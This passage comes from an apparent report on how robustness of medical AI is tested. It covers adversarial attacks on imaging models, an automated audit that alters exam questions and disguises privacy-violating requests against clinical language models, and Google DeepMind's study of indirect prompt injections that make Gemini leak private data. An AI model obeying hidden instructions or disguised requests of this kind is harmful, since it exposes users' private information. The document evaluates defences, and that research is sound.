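These protections work only if the developers learn little about the test patients. The test X-rays that the model got wrong reveal far more than a score or a yes-or-no answer, so the guarantees no longer apply if the developers use them to retrain the model.

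### Evidence from popular benchmarks

These precautions may seem excessive, because years of reuse have apparently done little harm to popular machine-learning benchmarks. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle. Competitors repeatedly checked their progress against one set of data, and a separate set determined the final ranking. The researchers, who included Hardt, a co-developer of the reusable holdout, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

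Recht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 after collecting new test images for well-known benchmarks. The models did worse on the new images but ranked in roughly the same order. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to learn from earlier results on the old images.

One likely reason is that many models make similar mistakes, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests. In the same way, the best of twenty defences stood out less when their scores were correlated.

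The drop on new images still matters to a hospital. According to the blog post *train test split* (2025), Recht distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too often, while contextual overfitting appears when the new data are different. The benchmark results are reassuring only about adaptive overfitting.

Even that reassurance may not extend to medical tests, mainly because they are much smaller. With 10,000 test images, the best of 1,000 equally good models would be expected to score only about 1.5 points too high, even if their scores were independent. With 100 patients, the best of just 20 would be expected to score 8.6 points too high. Defences' scores may also be less correlated than those of successive image classifiers, since one defence might retrain the model while another adds a filter. Kaggle competitors also know that a separate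 set will decide the winner, so they have reason not to overfit to the public ranking.

The simulations, by contrast, probably exaggerate the danger. Dwork and colleagues used pure noise, and the developer in Feng and colleagues' first simulation was trying to overfit. The risk for ordinary medical developers probably falls between that in the simulations and that in the benchmarks, but there is little direct evidence of where.

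### What more patients can't fix

The simplest remedy is to test on new patients, where a hospital can get them. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes three workflows for dividing newly collected data among the training, tuning and test sets as a model changes. A larger test set also makes the winner's score depend less on luck. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the expected error from selecting the winner.

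But adding patients improves only the estimate for unseen patients and seen attacks, one cell of the earlier two-by-two table. Suppose the twenty equal defences each have a true robust accuracy of 70% against the known attack set but only 40% against every attack in the threat model. If their scores are independent, the winner's expected score exceeds that 40% by 38.6 points with 100 patients, 34.3 with 400 and 30.9 with 10,000. Of each overestimate, 30 points are the gap between 70% and 40%, and only the rest comes from selection.

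Thresholdout can't close that gap either. It could give the collapsed network a high score under FGSM that also held for new patients, but the network would still fail under PGD.

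## Evidence from medical imaging

In medical imaging, the clearest measurement of the gap between how defences perform against known and new attacks comes from a January 2022 study by Levy and colleagues. They rebuilt five published defences, confirmed that they worked against the attacks their developers had used, and then designed new attacks with knowledge of each defence. Later studies have mostly used standard attacks, so it is harder to tell how much of their reported robustness would hold against an attacker who knows the defence.

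### Five published defences

The defences appeared between 2019 and 2021 at conferences on computer vision and medical imaging. The MGM detector learns how a network's last internal layer behaves on clean images and flags images that make it behave unusually. GMM does this separately for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. The ensemble averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. The denoiser defence trains the network itself to remove noise, and RBF adds layers to it that are meant to make it less sensitive to small changes.

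Levy and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for each defence and kept to the limit on pixel changes that its developers had used.

| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
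| RBF | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM | Retinal scans | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| RBF | Brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF | Skin lesions | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The first six rows give accuracy. The last two give the overlap between the model's outline of an abnormality and the correct outline, where 100 is a perfect match.

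Across the six classification tests, the adaptive attacks lowered accuracy by about 50 points more than the original attacks did. The denoiser's developers had never claimed it could withstand a white-box attacker, so Levy and colleagues attacked it using only substitute models, which still lowered accuracy to 3%.

RBF and GMM kept some accuracy because their gradients were harder to compute, but not enough to be useful. The RBF classifier only had to detect whether an X-ray showed any disease, and it was right 22.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

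In their reconstructions, Levy and colleagues kept the original architectures of three defences but substituted a standard network of similar size for the ensemble and for RBF. RBF did badly on clean images, and its developers' code was unavailable. The ensemble's developers had used private CT scans, and their architecture did badly on the public scans that Levy and colleagues used instead. The 0% for the ensemble is therefore a result for the general idea, not for the exact model its developers built.

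### Overfitting or a weak test

The gap between the last two columns could come from overfitting to the original attack or from an original attack that was too weak to test anything. The column for undefended models helps to tell which, because overfitting is the gain against known attacks minus the gain against all attacks.

The original attack was strong enough to reduce the undefended MGM classifier's accuracy to zero. The detector raised accuracy under that attack by 90.4 points, but it cannot have raised the true robust accuracy by more than 4 points, so at least 86.4 points of the apparent gain were overfitting to the known attack. The same calculation gives 80.4 points for the ensemble, and for GMM at least 26 points on X-rays and at least 38 on retinal scans.

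The MGM detector learned only from clean images, so a defence can overfit to a known attack without training on it, if its developers choose a design that happens to catch that attack.

The RBF result on chest X-rays looks more like the product of a weak test. The original attack left the undefended classifier with 62.3% accuracy, and adding the defence lowered this to 50%. Levy and colleagues don't report how the undefended classifier did under their stronger attack, so the defence may have helped a little, made no difference or done harm. On skin lesions, the defended model scored higher under the original attack than on clean images.

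### Training and testing on similar attacks

Levy and colleagues urged researchers to attack their own defences and publish the results. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) did not design attacks against their detectors. They also cited the MGM detector as effective, a year after Levy and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 4%.

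Researchers trained networks to recognise cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255, cut accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. They then trained five types of detector to tell attacked images from clean ones. When the attack was PGD, one of the two best detectors correctly classified 100% of CT images, 100% of mammograms and 90% of MRI scans.

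These high figures come from detectors trained on the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and is almost the same as PGD. The only other attack in the test was FGSM. On MRI scans, one detector was right on 85.8% of images in the BIM test and 73.3% in the FGSM test. Another was right on 70.9% and 96.5%, so accuracy didn't consistently fall on the less familiar attack. The comparison also doesn't cover attackers who try to get past the detector.

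Joel and colleagues also tested whether adding a detector to adversarial training improved accuracy. On a mixture of clean and BIM-attacked MRI scans, it lowered accuracy from 87.88% to 79.99%. They counted a clean image as an error if the detector wrongly rejected it, as a hospital would probably want.

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents RTDA, a method meant to protect networks against both attacks and changes in contrast. RTDA trains a network to classify attacked images correctly and to give similar predictions for the clean, attacked and artificially varied versions of each image. The researchers compared it with six other training methods, using five models per method.

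| Images | Amount of data | Result for RTDA under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 6,432 images | 3 to 5 points below ordinary adversarial training at larger budgets |
| Mammograms | 9,173 images | Best of all methods up to a budget of 8, then below 40% accuracy |
| Lung ultrasound | 3,119 frames from 195 videos | Above 70% accuracy at the largest budget, but never better than adversarial training |

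RTDA kept its accuracy on clean X-rays and mammograms but lost a little on ultrasound. This is useful to a hospital that is more concerned about changes in contrast than about attackers.

The experiment is, however, a weak test of robustness to new attacks. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained with seven steps of PGD and tested with 20, so the final attack was a longer version of the one in training. RTDA's training also included the changes in contrast used in the test. The researchers plan to test more types of attack.

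The mammogram result also depends on how the researchers measured the budget. They seem to have limited the total change across the image, not the change to each pixel. If so, a budget of 8 spread evenly over a mammogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels changes each pixel by only about 2/255. That may be one reason why even the undefended network stayed above 50% accuracy until the budget reached 5. They suggest instead that high-resolution images are harder to attack.

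The mammography experiment by Hao and colleagues, described earlier, also used PGD for both training and testing.

### Adversarial training tested with AutoAttack

Mouton and colleagues used a more demanding test in their April 2026 study. They trained with ten steps of PGD and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget of 4/255. Their training method, called TRADES, minimises this quantity for each image:

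$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + 5\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x with label y. The second term uses KL divergence to measure how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the attacker adds the perturbation δ, and penalises that change. The factor of 5 sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy.

| Images | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, AutoAttack | Loss |
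|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% | 18.6 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% | 9.8 points |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% | 13.6 points |
| CT slices of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% | 5.8 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% | 10.0 points |

These networks kept far more of their accuracy than the defences that Levy and colleagues attacked. The comparison favours Mouton and colleagues, because their networks were tested with AutoAttack, a public, standard tool, and nobody designed an attack for them. The ensemble that fell to 0% had also used adversarial training, so knowing that a model was adversarially trained does little to predict how it will do against a new attack. Still, AutoAttack has lowered the scores of many other defences, so the result is better evidence than another run of PGD would be.

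The chest X-ray task had two classes, so guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The network scored 33.7 points above that on clean images and 23.9 points above it under attack, which means it lost about 29% of its advantage over guessing.

The study by Mouton and colleagues mainly aimed to find out why ordinary networks are so fragile. They altered each training image so that a network mistook it for another, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a doctor, the images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still scored 59.24% on real tissue slides and 81.62% on real chest X-rays, where guessing would give 11% and 50%.

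The new network must have learned from the tiny patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns must also occur in real images. These patterns are useful for diagnosis but easy for an attacker to change. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on them, which helps explain why it lowers clean accuracy. When the researchers doubled the maximum perturbation used in training to 8/255, clean accuracy fell slightly further.

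### X-rays redrawn by an image generator

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, tested an attack that, unlike AutoAttack, does not limit how much the pixels can change. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures, redraws a patient's X-ray guided by a text input. The attacker adjusts the numerical form of that input until the classifier makes a mistake.

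The August 2026 study used three common types of network to compare this attack with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. One task was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the other was to detect many diseases at once. The table gives the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Task | Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
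|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 79.3% | 75.6% | 67.8% |
| | FGSM | 49.9% | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| | PGD | 45.3% | 74.5% | 66.3% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 45.0% | 68.9% | 53.4% |
| | Diffusion | 38.9% | 56.5% | 40.3% |
| Many diseases | None | 83.2% | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| | FGSM | 52.3% | 51.6% | 52.3% |
| | PGD | 56.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 53.7% | 53.8% | 50.8% |
| | Diffusion | 48.8% | 45.3% | 44.4% |

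The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column. Its images were also the most similar to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.908 (1 means identical). The Carlini–Wagner attack scored 0.849, PGD 0.812 and FGSM 0.516. Two other measures of image quality gave the same ranking.

Its lead over the pixel attacks may be partly because the researchers ran those attacks poorly. PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget, yet it did less in three of the six comparisons. It lowered the AUC of the undefended ResNet for atelectasis by only about one point.

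A clinician's reading of the X-ray stayed the same for 95.9% of the diffusion images in the atelectasis task but only 73.8% in the multi-disease task. In the other 26.2%, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a different output from the classifier isn't necessarily an error. Pal and colleagues say more radiologists need to repeat this check.

They then tested defences against the four attacks. The figures without a defence match those of the multi-disease EfficientNet, which had an AUC of 79.9% on clean images.

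| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 49.6% | 50.8% | 44.4% |
| Smoothing the image | 53.6% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 45.8% |
| JPEG compression | 52.5% | 53.3% | 52.5% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 56.8% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 58.1% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |

Adversarial training helped most, but images from the diffusion attack remained the hardest to classify. Even with the best defence, the AUC on these images was only slightly above chance.

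Pal and colleagues describe adding their own diffusion-generated images to the training data, so this result does not show a defence against pixel attacks failing on a new kind of attack. The stronger version of adversarial training raised the AUC by 9.2 points against diffusion images and by 5.8 to 10.3 points against the three pixel attacks. The gains apparently carried over to attacks that the network had not trained on, which is the opposite of overfitting to known attacks.

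This result is encouraging but uncertain, because Pal and colleagues don't state whether they made new attacked images for the retrained network. If they reused images made for the old one, some of the improvement could disappear when the attack targets the retrained network. They also don't report the retrained network's AUC on clean X-rays, so it's unclear whether retraining made it perform worse on them.

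### Why chest X-ray estimates differ

Pal and colleagues' results varied a lot by network and task. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues examined such differences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022). They describe it as the largest evaluation of its kind, covering three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases.

An initial review covered 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021. Every paper used a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine tested only one type of network. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, but with few steps and small budgets. Only two tested a strong defence.

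For their own experiments, they argued that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for chest X-rays, because one patient can have several diseases and radiologists often disagree. They proposed k-robust accuracy, which compares the k most likely diseases according to the labels with the k most likely according to the model:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k = \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(\text{labels}) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(\text{model})\,|}{k}$$

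If an image is labelled with pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and the attacked model's top three predictions include two of these, the image scores 67%. With k = 1, only the top prediction counts. The measure is harder to interpret for a patient with one labelled disease, because the labels don't determine which other diseases belong in the top three.

The choice of k changed which model looked most robust. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the models with PGD at a budget of 1/255, sometimes directly and sometimes with images made to fool another model. With k = 1, the most robust model was trained on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and averaged 15.4%. With k = 3, it was one trained on three datasets combined, which averaged 35.6%. An attack can push the correct disease out of first place but leave it in the top three, which counts as a failure only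 when k = 1.

The test images mattered too. A model trained and tested on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, had the highest 3-robust accuracy, 53.59%, more than three times the NIH model's score on the same images. But training and testing on the same dataset didn't reliably help. A ResNet did better on PadChest and a DenseNet did better on the NIH images, so developers who each tested one network on one dataset could easily have drawn opposite conclusions.

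Accuracy also depended on the attacker's aim. Ghamizi and colleagues designed an attack that steers a model towards diseases that rarely occur with the correct one, since such mistakes could be especially harmful. The model trained on combined data had a 3-robust accuracy of 32.12% against ordinary PGD and 11.12% against this attack.

Some of the variation arose because the attack failed to find errors. When the researchers raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, 3-robust accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but 1-robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. If both 1-robust figures come from the same images, 8.06% is at least 4.2 points too high. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps of PGD were too few to search the larger space. These models had no defence,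 so the error can't be due to overfitting to known attacks.

### Who knew the final attack

The studies differ most in whether the people who built the defence already knew the attack that tested it.

| Relationship between the defence and the final attack | Studies |
|---|---|
| Other researchers designed the attack after the defence was finished | Levy and colleagues |
| The builders chose a public attack that they had not used in training | Mouton and colleagues; Pal and colleagues, for pixel attacks |
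| The builders tested with the training attack or a close relative | Martínez-Martínez and colleagues; Joel and colleagues; Pal and colleagues, for diffusion |
| There was no defence | Ghamizi and colleagues |

Only the study in the first row tested defences against attacks that their builders could not have known. It also found the largest drops, but it covers just five defences, all from 2021 or earlier, so it cannot show how common such drops are. In the other studies, the low scores for undefended models show that those models were fragile, but they are not evidence that any defence was overfitted.

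None of these experiments followed a defence through several rounds and tested it with a new attack after each. Levy and colleagues' results show what can happen in a single round. If the developers of the MGM detector had kept rerunning their original attack, they would have seen about 90% accuracy every time. It is still unknown whether further rounds of repair would widen the gap or close it. The two earlier experiments that retrained medical classifiers for five iterations don't answer this, because they used the same type of universal attack throughout.

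## Evidence from clinical language models

In tests of medical image models, the perturbation budget limits the attacker and lets testers keep the original label, because a change of 4/255 can't turn a healthy lung into a diseased one. Text has no equivalent budget. Adding the word "not" to an exam question barely changes the text but reverses the answer, while two patients can describe the same illness in completely different words. Testers of a clinical language model therefore have to check that each altered question still has a correct answer and determine what it is. If the model answers in free text, the judge may also record false successes, like those in the bank's guardrail tests.

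Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) faced all of these problems in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They built an automated audit called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), in which language models attack other language models. They ran it on 15 general-purpose and medical models, and on 16 for exam questions. They released the paper in August 2025 and later revised it. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026, according to *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where several of the researchers work.

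### Attacks on exam questions

The main experiment used MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median model got 86% right. Pan and colleagues then told the models that more than one option could be correct, although each question still had only one right answer. The median score fell to 80%, and three models' scores fell by more than 35%. The researchers kept this instruction in place for the rest of the test.

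For each model, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly on its first try. An attacking agent, based on OpenAI's o3, had up to five attempts to make the model get each question wrong. It could use only six types of change, alone or in combination:

| Change | What the agent does | Correct answer afterwards | Valid questions, according to Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "None of the options are correct" | The replacement | About 100% |
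| Question inversion | Asks which options are *not* the best | All the other options | 96% |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | Unchanged | 86% |
| Narrative distraction | Inserts irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness | Unchanged | About 100% |
| Cognitive bait | Adds sentences that favour a wrong option | Unchanged | No figure given |
| Physiological impossibility | Changes one number to an impossible value and adds an option that points this out | The added option | 97% |

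The agent received the model's earlier answers and avoided combinations of changes that had already failed. It tried one or two changes at a time in the first three attempts and larger combinations in the last two. Each attempt started from the original question, so changes did not accumulate, and the agent stopped as soon as the model got the altered question wrong.

The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most resistant, failing on 69%. The differences Pan and colleagues report between models imply failure rates of 77% for o3, 80% for DeepSeek-R1, and 100% for Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-3 and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. When the researchers ran the whole attack three times on three of the models, the results varied by only a few percentage points.

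These are attack success rates per question, with up to five attempts at each. If a model answered 86% of the original questions correctly and attacks then succeeded on 94% of those, its robust accuracy would be about 5%.

### Whether the changed questions keep their correct answers

A model's failure on an altered question counts only if the testers have the right answer to that question. The 96%, 86% and 97% in the table come from two physicians' checks of 100 altered questions for each of three types of change. Pan and colleagues treat two other types, answer negation and narrative distraction, as valid because of how the altered questions were constructed.

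Faulty questions are too rare to explain a median of 94%. But they are probably more common among the successful attacks than in the physicians' samples, because when the answer key is wrong, even a medically correct answer is usually marked as a failure. Suppose 5% of altered questions are faulty and a model fails 95% of those. If it fails 60% of the valid ones, about 8% of its recorded failures come from faulty questions. If a better model fails only 10% of the valid ones, the share is about 33%. As models improve, physicians would therefore need to check more of the successful attacks directly.

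A further problem with answer negation is that many exam questions ask for the "most appropriate" treatment or the "most likely" cause. After the correct option is removed, one of those left may still be the most appropriate or most likely, so a model that chooses it isn't clearly wrong.

Question inversion was the most effective single change, with an average success rate of 60%, but it also makes the scoring stricter. If the original question had five options, the model must now select the other four, and Pan and colleagues count a partial list as wrong. A model with an independent 95% chance of judging each of the five options correctly would get the complete set right only 77% of the time.

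In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 still answered correctly after each of four attacks on a question about why a patient had caught the same infection twice. In the fifth attack, the agent inverted the question to ask for the wrong explanations and added an irrelevant remark about a puppy's vaccinations. The model selected three of the four wrong explanations but left out "Lack of necessary vaccination", and its answer counted as a complete failure. The remark may well have caused the omission, but the model did not mistake the right explanation for a wrong one.

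Pan and colleagues acknowledge that inversion, negation and extra options are unlikely in a clinic. They classify these as tests of a model's capacity and argue that failing them suggests memorisation. That is plausible, but models could also fail because they handle unfamiliar question formats badly. Doctors' scores on the same altered questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The missing control

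Because the audit keeps only questions that a model answered correctly once, some of the selected answers will be lucky guesses. Suppose a model always answers some questions correctly and picks at random from five options on the rest. If it scores 86%, about 4% of its correct answers are guesses. Those answers could change after any alteration to the question, including a harmless one.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a harmless rewording made a model change its answer 10% of the time, five independent rewordings would produce at least one wrong answer on 41% of questions. The obvious control is to ask each question five more times, or reword it harmlessly five times, and count how often the model fails. Pan and colleagues do not describe such a run in their methods or their stability analysis. The stability analysis repeats the attacks, so it shows that the failure rate is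 reproducible but not how many of the failures the attacks caused.

Random variation in the answers probably explains only a small part of the failures, because the researchers set every model except o3 to give its most probable answer each time. Sensitivity to harmless rewording could matter more. If five attempts are independent and equally effective, a 94% failure rate implies a 43% chance of failure per attempt, which is hard to attribute to harmless rewording. The 69% rate for o4-mini implies only a 21% chance per attempt, so a control for harmless rewording could considerably change the results for the most resistant models.

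The test also needs a control for the instruction that several options may be correct. Pan and colleagues write that they kept questions the models had answered correctly in their unmodified form. If so, the instruction alone could have caused many failures in Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-3 and MedGemma, the three models whose scores it had already cut by more than 35%.

Still, question inversion succeeded 60% of the time by itself, so these controls are very unlikely to eliminate the effect. The experiment shows that exam scores greatly overstate how well these models cope with altered questions, but not that 94% of their correct answers were memorised or unsafe.

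### Open-ended clinical cases

The second experiment used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer refers the patient to an emergency department. Two physicians on the team kept only criteria that an answer clearly meets or fails, which left 192 cases. The best model, o3, scored only 42% before any attack.

Pan and colleagues attacked the six best models. For each case, the agent chose a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the user's message to make the model fail it, using cognitive bait, distraction or an impossible number. The models failed 76% of the time on average, and each failed more than 70% of the time. The differences between them were not statistically significant.

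This result is more relevant to a hospital than the exam result because the agent had only one attempt per case and used the more realistic types of change. In a real record, a missing decimal point could easily turn a blood creatinine level of 4.2 into 42. The physicians judged between 92% and 97% of the altered messages valid, depending on the type of change.

The lack of a control is still a problem because a model may mention a piece of advice in one answer and omit it from the next after a trivial change in wording. If that happened 30% of the time, the attack would not have caused a large part of the 76%.

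The models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. MedGemma did relatively better on HealthBench and GPT-4o much worse. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had optimised models for particular benchmarks. But choosing an option and advising a patient are different skills, so we would expect some change in the ranking even without such optimisation.

### Privacy and bias

The privacy test had 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaking US or European privacy rules. On average, the models fulfilled 86% of them without any attack. A reminder to follow the rules lowered this to 67%. Pan and colleagues then disguised the requests, for example by adding a kind motive or an unrelated task, and tried them on the ten models that had responded best to the reminder. The average rate of leaks rose to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 73%. Since the models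 already fulfilled most of the undisguised requests, developers could have found most of this problem through validation.

For the bias test, the researchers used 415 multiple-choice questions on topics such as triage and treatment. They asked each question five times in its original form and five times after a change, then compared the majority answers, so random variation is less of a concern here. Adding a sentence that invoked a common reasoning error, such as deferring to authority, changed the answer in 81% of cases. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so in about 24% of cases.

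These questions deliberately left out clinical detail, and many had no single correct answer, so a changed answer is not always a mistake. A model can reasonably consider a senior doctor's opinion in a referral letter. The agent also chose whichever identity or tone seemed most likely to change the answer, so 24% is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical patient's background.

### How well the judges agreed with clinicians

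The exam and bias questions are multiple choice, so a program can score them. Pan and colleagues used language models to judge the free-text answers and compared the models' verdicts with physicians'. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians on 189 of 197 HealthBench items (95.9%), and GPT-4o agreed on 186 of 200 privacy items (93%). Anthropic's Claude models mostly gave the same verdicts, so the results don't seem to depend on one company's models.

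The researchers also cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.952 as evidence that their privacy judge is reliable, but this value measures how well two physicians agreed with each other. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The high value shows that the task is clear, but it doesn't show that the judge does it well. The 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because if 86% of the sampled answers were leaks, a judge that called every answer a leak would be right 86% of the time.

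The least accurate judge, a detector of medical falsehoods, was right on 82% of 260 answers. The team used it to score the models' answers to a set of difficult questions, without attacking the models.

### The age of the models

The audit's results are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The newest model version in the audit dates from June 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models tested, including GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pan and colleagues repeated some tests in January 2026, but they used the same versions of o3, Qwen3 and MedGemma.

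The June 2026 study *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* tested eleven models, including the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It used different scenarios and scoring from DAS, so it can't show whether those two models would do better under DAS. Both models have since been replaced too.

Rerunning the audit would be cheap. Pan and colleagues put the cost of attacking 100 exam questions at $8 to $12 per model and the cost of the bias test at about $10.

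### Goodhart's law and fresh questions

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". MedQA is an obvious candidate for this problem because its questions are public and high scores attract attention. Developers can deliberately or accidentally train a model on the questions, raising its score without improving its medical reasoning.

Pan and colleagues claim that DAS bypasses Goodhart's law because the agent writes new questions every time, so a model cannot memorise them. They concede in the same paper that developers could overfit to the listed attacks, and they invite others to add more.

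The concession is more convincing than the claim, because fresh questions protect against contamination but not against overfitting to a method of attack. The agent can choose and combine the six types of change but may not invent new ones. Because the code is public, a developer could use it to produce thousands of altered questions, train a model on them and then run DAS again. The failure rate might fall sharply even if the model remained just as vulnerable to other changes.

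Developers could overfit to DAS without trying to cheat. Pan and colleagues suggest feeding the failed conversations back into training, which is a sensible way to repair a model. But DAS would then be part of the known attack set, and a model's DAS score would be much weaker evidence of robustness.

The choice of attacker could also affect the ranking. The agent runs on o3, and the two most resistant models on the exam questions were o4-mini and o3 itself, both from OpenAI. This may be a coincidence, or these models may be better, but an agent based on another company's model could have found different weaknesses.

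Nobody repaired a model during the audit, so its results can't show how much a defence overfits. SafeMed-R1 did undergo repair, but the evidence on it includes a score on a fixed collection of harmful medical requests and no attack designed against the finished model. Work outside medicine directly compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences.

### Eight defences for Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. The user asks for a summary of the email, and the model follows the hidden instructions instead. A clinical language model that reads referral letters or patients' messages could be attacked the same way.

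The attacker tried to make Gemini send out private information from the user's conversation. A program checked whether the model had issued a working command containing the right information, so no judge had to interpret the answer. The conversations were synthetic, and the attacker could not see the ones in the final test. A hidden instruction therefore had to work across many users to get a high score.

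Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes hidden instructions and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. TAP tries many rewordings and drops the unpromising ones. Without a defence, the best of these attacks succeeded 100% of the time at extracting a passport number through a calendar entry.

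They then tested eight defences in that scenario. The fixed attacks used instructions developed against undefended Gemini 2.0, while the adaptive attacks used instructions developed with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes prompt injection and shows examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
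| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to trust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Ends the prompt with an instruction not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text with improbable word sequences | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
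| Retrieved-data classifier | Has another model check whether the response follows instructions in outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has another model check whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Examples in the prompt lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks by 32.4 points, but the adaptive result shows that the true reduction was at most 1.6 points. Spotlighting had looked very effective against the fixed versions of Actor-Critic and Beam Search. Once the attacks could adapt, Actor-Critic's success rate rose from 18% to 82.4%, and Beam Search's rose from 13% to 64.8%.

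The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack, but did worse in the other eight, most clearly against the retrieved-data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect a problem similar to gradient masking. A real attacker could use either version, so the safer estimate for each defence is the higher of its two figures, which for the retrieved-data classifier is 68.2% rather than 14.8%.

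Two defences held up well against an adaptive attack. The warning has a drawback, since a user may want the model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers are probably overfitted to this simple scenario, in which the attacker needs only one command to succeed.

Other research from 2025 found the same pattern across a range of published defences.

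### What adversarial fine-tuning changed

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind trained the model itself to ignore hidden instructions. The team used its attack programs to produce thousands of successful injections and paired them with responses in which the model carried out the user's original request. The training data included the email task but not the calendar task. The researchers then developed new attacks against the trained model and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0:

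| Task | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, used in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, not used in training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, and part of the benefit carried over to the calendar task. The average overstates the model's robustness, though, because an attacker would choose TAP. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on the email task but only 5 on the calendar task.

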